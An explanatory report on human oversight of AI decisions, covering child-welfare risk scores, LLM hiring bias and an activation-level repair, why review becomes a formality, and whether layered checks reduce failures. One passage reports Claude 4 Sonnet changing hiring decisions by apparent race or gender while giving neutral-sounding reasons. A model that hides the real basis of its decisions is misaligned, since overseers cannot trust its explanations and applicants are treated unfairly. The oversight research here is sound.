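Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, though they might guess a candidate's gender from a career history. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, gender and nationality were two of only six facts about each applicant, and the generic AI graded them openly. Reviewers who cannot see a characteristic have less opportunity to act on their own preference about it or to follow an AI's. Masking may explain some of the better result at Jobindex. It cannot explain why the combination did better there, because every group of recruiters worked under the same masking.

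The order of work also differed. The professionals in the experiment saw the AI's grades and had to choose one of two applicants. Jobindex recruiters could accept or reject the AI's candidates and then look for more, and they achieved the best ratio in this last step. Being able to add candidates gives reviewers a way to correct a skewed list that accepting and rejecting alone does not. The city's caseworkers are closer to the professionals in the experiment, because they see only the 1,000 applications that the model picked.

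The studies also measured different things. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated how much an applicant's gender changed the choice when education, age, income and interview score were the same. Kaya and Bogers compared the share of all women in the database whom recruiters contacted with the share of all men, whatever their qualifications. If Jobindex received many vacancies for electricians one month, the women's share could fall relative to the men's even if every recruiter treated equally qualified women and men alike. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired, so employers could still favor one gender when hiring from a balanced list of contacts.

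The experiment is better evidence on whether reviewers resist a biased AI, because the researchers controlled which AI each person had. But participants did artificial tasks for a few euros. Jobindex is better evidence of what can happen in a real workplace with professional recruiters and masked CVs. Neither supports a general claim that human review makes AI fairer. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025) say in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* that nobody has yet established whether algorithmic hiring is less biased than the low-tech alternatives.

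### Overrides in child-welfare screening

The longest record of people overriding an AI system in decisions where race is at issue comes from American child welfare. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will later remove the child from home. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, but supervisors can override that default.

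*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares what staff did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
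| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff reduced the gap by 10.8 points compared with the tool alone, but the gap barely changed from the years before the tool. The hypothetical rule would also have led to more investigations, covering 58% of all children, so its cut-off, rather than the scores, may explain some of its wider gap. A county that automated the decision would probably have picked a cut-off to match its number of investigators.

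The figures above come from a second analysis, done after the county supplied corrected data. The racial gaps remained, but the tool alone went from being 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which was more accurate. The published code and the county's second look led to the correction, as advocates of openness would hope, but only because the county was willing to share its records.

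Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never intended to use it without supervision. They instead compared referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, using data from 2010 to 2020. Referrals involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals from home nearly in half, by about 1.7 points. The effects were largest for high-risk referrals, where the default applied. Vaithianathan helped develop Allegheny's tool and others like it, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

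These two accounts credit different parties, but both can be right. Staff using the tool may have been fairer than either the tool alone or staff without it.

A randomised trial in another American county found something similar. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-protection workers access to a risk score for some of the 4,681 children in the trial. Without the score, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at similar risk. When teams had the score, both groups were investigated at about the same rate. But only 170 of the children were Black, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

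Workers with the score did not investigate more children overall, or more of those with high scores. But children's later hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and a broader index of harm showed a statistically significant improvement. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, partly because they avoided investigating Hispanic and low-income families disproportionately. The score summarised a family's history, while the workers knew what the caller had just reported. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that combining the two should help in this case, because each provided information the other lacked.

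*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and did not account for the family's circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score. This independence protects families from biased scores but not from biased caseworkers.

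### Changing the model itself

Reviewers deal with bias one case at a time, while someone who has the weights can try to remove it from the model. Researchers have tested this removal most directly in hiring.

Auditors can usually find bias without access to a model's weights. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed only in the candidate's name, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. The later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favour of typically Black names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. An employer that still relies on a 2023 audit might be guarding against a bias that its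 current model doesn't have.

A model can also pass a simple fairness test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models various instructions not to discriminate. With a bare CV and a short prompt, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. They returned when the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Under the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. Other models had gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports a similar preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs, which an instruction to be fair also failed to remove.

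Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender and found none. They then looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Each time, the model gave plausible, neutral-sounding reasons and mentioned neither race nor gender. A recruiter who read one of these explanations would see no sign that a different name would have reversed the decision.

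Their repair works on a model's activations. They ran a model on invented texts about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race inside the model. They found another for gender in the same way. While the model reads a CV, the program measures how far each activation, v, lies along u, and moves it to the midpoint between the two groups, b:

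new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

The rest of the activation stays the same. The program does this at every layer and for every word or piece of a word, so that later layers receive much less information about the candidate's race or gender.

Across four open-weight models, this usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni network. That test compared two historically Black universities with two mostly white ones. Removing names, as Jobindex does, leaves such clues in place. The method also lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, with the smallest model losing most.

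These models are old now, and the tests compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. The tests also left out the detailed job descriptions a real employer would supply. The repair aims at one kind of fairness, that two people with the same CV get the same answer. It doesn't resolve the conflict between precision and false positive rates. If the city used the repair to hide nationality from its benefit model, the model would still reflect the city's lopsided fraud records.

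### Who would make the repair

Changing activations in this way requires white-box access. An employer that rents a closed model through an online service can test it for bias and rewrite the prompt, but must ask the developer to change the model's internals. With an open-weight model, the employer can make the repair itself, and an outside researcher can check that it works. The same access lets someone push the activations towards one group instead of the midpoint, so an auditor should test the version in use rather than the published one.

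It is less clear whether employers will make the repair. It requires skilled staff and may make the model slightly worse at other tasks. Employers must also measure the bias first, and some may prefer not to, because this creates a record that a rejected candidate could use in court.

The law gives companies some reason to check their hiring tools for bias. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to large employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. A supplier facing such claims has a strong incentive to fix its models, and it can do so whether or not it publishes the weights.

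Rejected applicants would benefit most from a repair to the model, although they have the least power to make one. If the model is open, a group acting for them can hire an expert to repair a copy and publish the results. The employer does not have to install the repaired copy, but would find it harder to argue that nothing could be done.

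## Why does human review become a formality, and what prevents it?

Review becomes a formality when a caseworker signs every file but would have signed it whatever it contained. Caseworkers have hundreds of cases, a manager and a monthly target, whereas participants in an experiment usually judge a few dozen cases and have nothing to lose by disagreeing with the AI.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that reviewers must meet to reduce risk reliably. They need causal power, meaning they can change the outcome, which they can't do if, for example, their stop button doesn't work. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to recognise a problem and choose an action that would fix it. They need self-control, which means they can choose freely, follow through and stay attentive. They also need fitting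 intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk.

Philosophers require roughly the same causal power, knowledge and self-control before they hold someone morally responsible. Sterz and colleagues therefore describe effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one. Caseworkers who cannot change a decision may likewise lose interest in the facts behind it, though the experiment measured people's feelings rather than their effort.

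The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, used the same four conditions to criticise common assumptions about oversight. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the EDPS disputes, for example, that reviewers always have the authority to disagree, know when they should, and can take over immediately. It also warns organisations against using human review to justify a defective system.

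### Time, evidence and authority

Suppose each of the city's caseworkers has 1,200 hours a year for reading files, and a proper review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing the 1,000 applications with the highest scores takes 750 hours, which one caseworker can do. But if the city wants a person to check all 20,000 scores, the work takes 15,000 hours and requires twelve and a half caseworkers. If the city has only two, they can spend about seven minutes on each file.

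Disagreeing also takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a caseworker can approve a score in five minutes but needs 45 minutes to override one, which requires reading the whole file, phoning the applicant and writing down the reasons. Two caseworkers have time for at most 1,100 overrides a year, or 5.5% of the files. If the model gets 10% of its scores wrong, at least 900 errors a year will go uncorrected, however skilled the caseworkers are.

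More time helps only if the caseworker has something to check the score against, such as the applicant's answers on the phone. The EDPS points out that in fields such as credit scoring, reviewers often have no natural baseline for judging a decision independently.

Poland's job centres lacked several of these conditions. From 2014 to 2019 they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the program, but according to EDPS they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

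Reviewers may hold back even when they are allowed to override a system because, as EDPS notes, people fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. Agreeing is safer, since caseworkers who followed the score can cite it as their reason. Outside experts can also lack authority. When the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

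Targets can remove the motive to look for errors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients. EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. It classes this as a failure of intentions, since the staff had the power and the understanding to intervene. That judgment is a little harsh, because they were doing what their managers rewarded, much as the hiring and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their employer's interests first.

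Some organisations may want only a reviewer's sign-off. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crediting Humans* that European limits on fully automated decisions have led organisations to add people to automated processes only as a formality.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem that even a well-staffed office with good managers has. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. They also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate. Because the operator now does the job less often, they may be out of practice when the machine fails.

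Bainbridge, whom EDPS quotes, concluded that the operator "has been given an impossible task" because a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, only whether the results seem acceptable. This argument is strongest where the reviewer has to repeat the machine's calculation. It is weaker for a caseworker who can phone the applicant for new evidence.

Reviewers' attention suffers too. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. Investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Sterz and colleagues explain self-control with a similar case, in which supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. The supervisor then cannot do the job properly, even with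 the best intentions.

The best-known evidence on fading skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced software to mark possible growths during the examination. The study compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

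Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and guessed that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

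A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

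| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. Adjusting for differences between the patients removes nearly all of the lasting gain suggested by their later figure of 36.3%. For experienced doctors, the results do not rule out a lasting drop of up to about 5 points.

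The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone, but most hospitals plan to keep their AI. The Polish situation is closer to the one that matters for oversight, in which someone who routinely uses AI has to notice when it has missed something.

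### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Organisations can restore some of these conditions by hiring more reviewers, letting them override a score without a manager's signature, and counting a well-reasoned override as finished work. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from places that lacked them, such as the Polish job centres. Researchers have done more to test changes in how people use the AI's output.

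A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A caseworker then has to read the file to reach a verdict, and the AI's score cannot influence that first reading. EDPS recommends considering this for work that isn't urgent, and mentions radiologists who already do it.

Asking people for their own judgement first does not stop them from deferring to an AI afterwards. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which everyone gave an estimate before consulting the AI. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was right most of the time, and could revise their answers. They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. If they had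 accepted all of its original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not reliably improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. A bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

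The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, and for each one they saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half also got the model's suggestions on what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, while the model was again right 75% of the time. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Even with time, outside evidence and reasonable pay, they changed about as many correct answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to correct ones.

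Another ten people did the research without any AI and averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 of the others. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a good researcher evidently didn't need the AI's answer. Both studies used old models and people without expertise in the subjects. Because everyone gave a first estimate, neither study can show how much the estimate helped.

### Explanations and feedback

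Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance only slightly on average. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. An explanation should still help reviewers if it gives them something they can check. For instance, a caseworker who learns that a score depends on a gap in income can ask the applicant about the gap.

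Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

People may need to learn which explanations to trust, and few experiments give them the chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' discouraging average. Only ten gave participants the right answer afterwards, in at least some conditions. With this feedback, people with AI did 0.12 standard deviations better than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Without it, they did 0.17 worse, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

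The gap between results with and without feedback was wider when the AI gave explanations. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and explanations without feedback with a loss of 0.31. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, but the gain is based on only 24 results and could be due to chance. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

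Caruso and colleagues found that feedback can also make people more reluctant to report errors when errors are rare. The city would learn the truth only about the applicants it investigates, not those caseworkers release, so its feedback to caseworkers would be lopsided. It could pay a random sample of released applicants on time, check their claims afterwards, and show caseworkers both the errors they missed and the overrides they got wrong.

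### Sending people fewer cases

Reviewers would have more time for each case if the AI decided the cases it was sure about. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to choose those cases, which they tested on fact-checking. The AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability x of being true. The researchers calibrated these numbers, so that about 80% of statements rated at 0.8 were in fact true. Anyone who always follows a calibrated AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people got right when they saw the rating x. A statement should go to a person when

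V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They were more accurate than the AI when its rating was between 0.33 and 0.69, and less accurate outside that range. At 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was most unsure.

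The second stage tested five designs on new participants. The table adds the AI alone for comparison.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| People, with the rating reduced to three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere without its rating | 74.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere with its rating | 74.9% |

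Dividing the cases brought a small but statistically significant improvement over the AI alone. Showing people the rating on their share of the cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best accuracy possible from combining people's own assessments with the AI's, and it was no higher than that of the design in the last row. This is further evidence that recording a first judgement adds little accuracy, at least where an organisation can automate the cases where the AI is confident.

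Participants were overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same V(x) to estimate the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the predicted gain over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. If people decided every case with Sol's help, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone. These predictions apply to members of the public checking neutral facts, and specialists with their own sources of evidence might do better.

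If the city's two caseworkers reviewed only uncertain scores, and 13.9% of the 20,000 scores were uncertain, they would have about 52 minutes per file instead of seven, but nobody would read the rest. A model that learned from the city's lopsided fraud records could give confident but wrong scores in two districts and still look well calibrated against those same records. The city should therefore also send caseworkers a random sample of the confident scores. EDPS adds that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm and does not protect people outside the sample.

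### Planting known errors

Airports use threat image projection to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. The software adds fictional weapons or bombs to X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed one, and the airport gets a record of each screener's performance. EDPS recommends similar tests for people who supervise automated decisions, but it does not report how many more threats screeners catch with this method.

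Planted errors should help somewhat, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose 2% of the city's 20,000 scores are wrong, and the city mixes in 600 old files with known answers and deliberately wrong scores. Caseworkers would see an error about once in 20 files instead of once in 50. At seven minutes each, the extra files would take about 70 hours a year. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or caseworkers will learn to recognise the tests and pay less attention to the other files. Caseworkers may also override more correct scores, so the city should include old files with correct scores too.

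### Measuring whether review is real

Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were using their own judgement. The question is reasonable, but the figure is not enough to answer it. The table below shows three invented offices that each review 10,000 cases and override 5% of them.

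| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Errors caught | 500 | 25 | 500 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 475 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors after review | 0 | 950 | 1,500 |

Office A's reviewers make no mistakes, Office B's override one case in twenty at random, and Office C's miss three-quarters of the errors. A target for overrides would make the override rate even less informative, because reviewers could meet it by overriding cases at random, as Office B's do.

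The city can distinguish these offices by their detection rate and false override rate, which it can estimate from files with known answers. If caseworkers also record a verdict before they see the score, the city can count how often they switch to the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Caseworkers who switch equally often whether the model is right or wrong add nothing after they see the score. Giving them a few files each month without a score would show whether their unaided judgement is getting worse, which the Polish study measured in doctors.

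The office's computer records can reveal problems with time and authority. They show how long each file was open and whether the caseworker looked at the supporting documents before approving it. The city should also track how often managers reverse an override and how many days pass before an override takes effect. It could also compare the override rate in the last week of each month with the rate for the rest of the month. If the rate drops whenever targets are due, the caseworkers are probably responding to the targets rather than the files.

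## Do more layers of review make failure less likely?

An organisation whose reviewers miss errors can add another layer of review instead of trying to improve the first. Suppose each layer misses a share m of the faults that reach it, and a fault that one layer misses is no harder than any other for the next to catch. Then k layers together miss a share

m^k

Three layers of review that each miss 30% of faults together miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. Out of 1,000 faults, 300 get past the first layer, 90 past the second and 27 past the third, although no reviewer has improved. Engineers use the same reasoning when they give a car two separate brake circuits.

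### Shared blind spots

The calculation depends entirely on independence. Now suppose that 20% of faults are invisible to every layer, while each layer still misses 30% overall. Of 1,000 faults, 200 are invisible, so each layer must be missing 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. Only those 800 benefit from repeated checking, and three layers together miss

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2 + 0.0016 = 0.2016

or about 20.2%, more than seven times as many as before.

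| Layers | Faults missed per 1,000, independent layers | Faults missed per 1,000, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 213 |
| 3 | 27 | 202 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 200 |

A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the 20.2% only to 20.0%. A much worse checker, who misses half of all faults but works from different evidence and doesn't share the blind spot, would lower it to 10.1%.

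Layers can also miss the same faults without sharing a complete blind spot, because some faults are harder to see than others. If each layer misses 10% of the easier half of the faults and 50% of the harder half, it misses 30% overall. Three such layers together miss 6.3%, rather than the 2.7% they would miss if all faults were equally hard to see. In the Spanish trial of simulated consultations, for example, doctors often made the same mistakes as the AI even when they could not see its suggestions.

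In AI review, shared documentation is a common source of blind spots. If the developer describes the city's fraud records as complete, the internal tester, the outside auditor and the city's own analysts may all plan their tests on that assumption. A shared test set has the same effect. If everyone tests the model on old case files from investigations that focused mostly on two districts, everyone will find that it predicts fraud well in those districts.

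A third, newer source of shared error is the case summary written by AI. If every caseworker, supervisor and appeals officer reads summaries from the same tool, a hospital stay that the tool leaves out will be missing from what all of them read. Buying the summaries and the scores from different suppliers may help, though models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes.

To find an overlap, the city would have to give two layers the same planted errors and count how many both miss. Measuring each layer separately wouldn't reveal it, because every layer misses 30% in both columns of the table. Out of 100 errors, two independent layers would both miss about nine, while two layers that share the 20% blind spot would both miss about 21. The test will still miss some overlap, because nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of.

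### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known image of layered defences comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), he compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses that open, close and move over time, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some holes come from mistakes by front-line workers. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, which Reason called latent conditions and which may do no harm for years.

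Latent conditions are the more useful part of the model for AI, because one early decision, such as the city's choice to train on its old fraud records, can put a hole in the same place in several slices. The image doesn't show this well, because people tend to picture holes scattered at random, as they would be if the layers failed independently. The model also gives no way to work out how often the holes line up, and the image suggests that adding a slice can't make things worse.

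### How extra checks can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan disputed that last assumption. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the American government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which apply to many kinds of checking.

An extra component can fail in a way that destroys the whole system. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's illustration, in which 40% of aircraft engine failures, such as fires, disable all the other engines too. Suppose each engine fails once in 1,000 flights (an invented figure) and a plane can fly on any one engine. In 10,000 flights, a plane with one engine would crash about ten times, one with two engines about eight times, and one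 with three about twelve times. The third engine adds another chance of fire but hardly any protection, because two engines seldom fail separately on the same flight.

For guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers. Software had this problem too when the second maintainer of xz planted the backdoor. A reviewer who can only read and object poses less of this risk than one who can change the system.

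Sagan's second reason is that people, unlike engines, know about each other and may do less because they expect someone else to catch the problem. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people took part in its reviews. Norman, a design specialist, suspects that the fault got through partly because there were so many reviewers. This is a guess, and they would also have missed the fault if they had all relied on a drawing that contained the error.

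The third reason is that people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in the booster joint that failed in January 1986. Managers at the company that made the boosters at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of known risks. In the city, a manager might lower the cut-off score so that the model flags 2,000 applicants instead of 1,000, expecting caseworkers to catch the mistakes. The caseworkers would then have half as much time for each file.

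All of this shows that extra checks can backfire, but not how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan's curves rest on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, at about 84% effective together, and six are useless. If each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, as Bunn assumed, the best number is five, at about 92%. If the reduction is only 5%, six guards are more than 99% effective. Nobody had data to choose between these assumptions, so Bunn recommended collecting data from mock attacks, much as the city could use planted errors.

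Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* later modeled the three reasons in a computer simulation. Insiders made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not cause a backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. The simulation used no data on real guards either, and it assumed that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stayed fixed while their number grew. The city could create the same conditions by hiring ten reviewers and leaving one manager to supervise them.

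### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have much better evidence, because many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

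Much of what hospitals call double-checking involves little independent checking. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study of more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of them. Nurses checked independently about 1% of the time. In 93% of checks they shared information, for example by telling the second nurse what the dose should be. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less serious errors. But nurses made fewer errors when they chose to ask for a second check that the policy didn't require, 29 per 100 doses compared with 37. Perhaps they asked when they had a doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for.

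*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons nurses skip the second check, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a medicine that a senior colleague has prepared.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a trial in which the checks were independent. In simulated hospital work with planted errors, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines both alone and in pairs. The last column below shows the rate that the layer arithmetic predicts if each nurse in a pair is as good as the average single checker in that row.

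| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by a pair | Predicted for two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse provided about half the predicted gain. Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, while less experienced nurses gained nothing from checking in pairs (their apparent loss could be due to chance). In a sign of the shirking that Sagan described, less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

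Westbrook, who led the trial, wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. That supports her case, though other changes over those months could have hidden a small effect. She is less convincing when she reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when working alone. This presumably refers to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together caught more errors than nurses working alone.

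Other trials found more benefit from a second checker. In a simulation, pairs of nurses found more errors when they double-checked, but still missed many (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*). In a randomised trial in emergency departments, doctors regularly cross-checked each other's patients, and ACEP Now's *Cross-checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports fewer medical errors. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports that most of the improvement was in near misses. Emergency patients usually have a single doctor who decides quickly on incomplete information, so a colleague can contribute more than someone rechecking a label.

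A specific instruction can matter more than a second person. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist included an instruction to verify the patient's identity. The city could give its second reviewer a specific task, such as phoning the applicant about any gap in income, instead of asking for another look at the file.

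### Double reading of mammograms

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled 17 comparisons of double and single reading. With double reading, programmes found more cancers but also called back more healthy women for further tests. Programmes with a procedure for settling disagreements between the two readers found roughly 8% more cancers than with single reading and called back about 6% fewer women. Layers of review can therefore reduce both missed problems and false alarms if disagreements lead to a closer look rather than an automatic recall.

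An 8% gain is still well below what we would expect if the two readers' misses were independent. If each radiologist missed 30% of cancers, as at the American hospital that Evans and colleagues studied, an independent second reader would raise detection from 70% to 91%, a gain of 30%. Readers in these programmes may miss fewer cancers to begin with, but some cancers are also so faint that both readers miss them.

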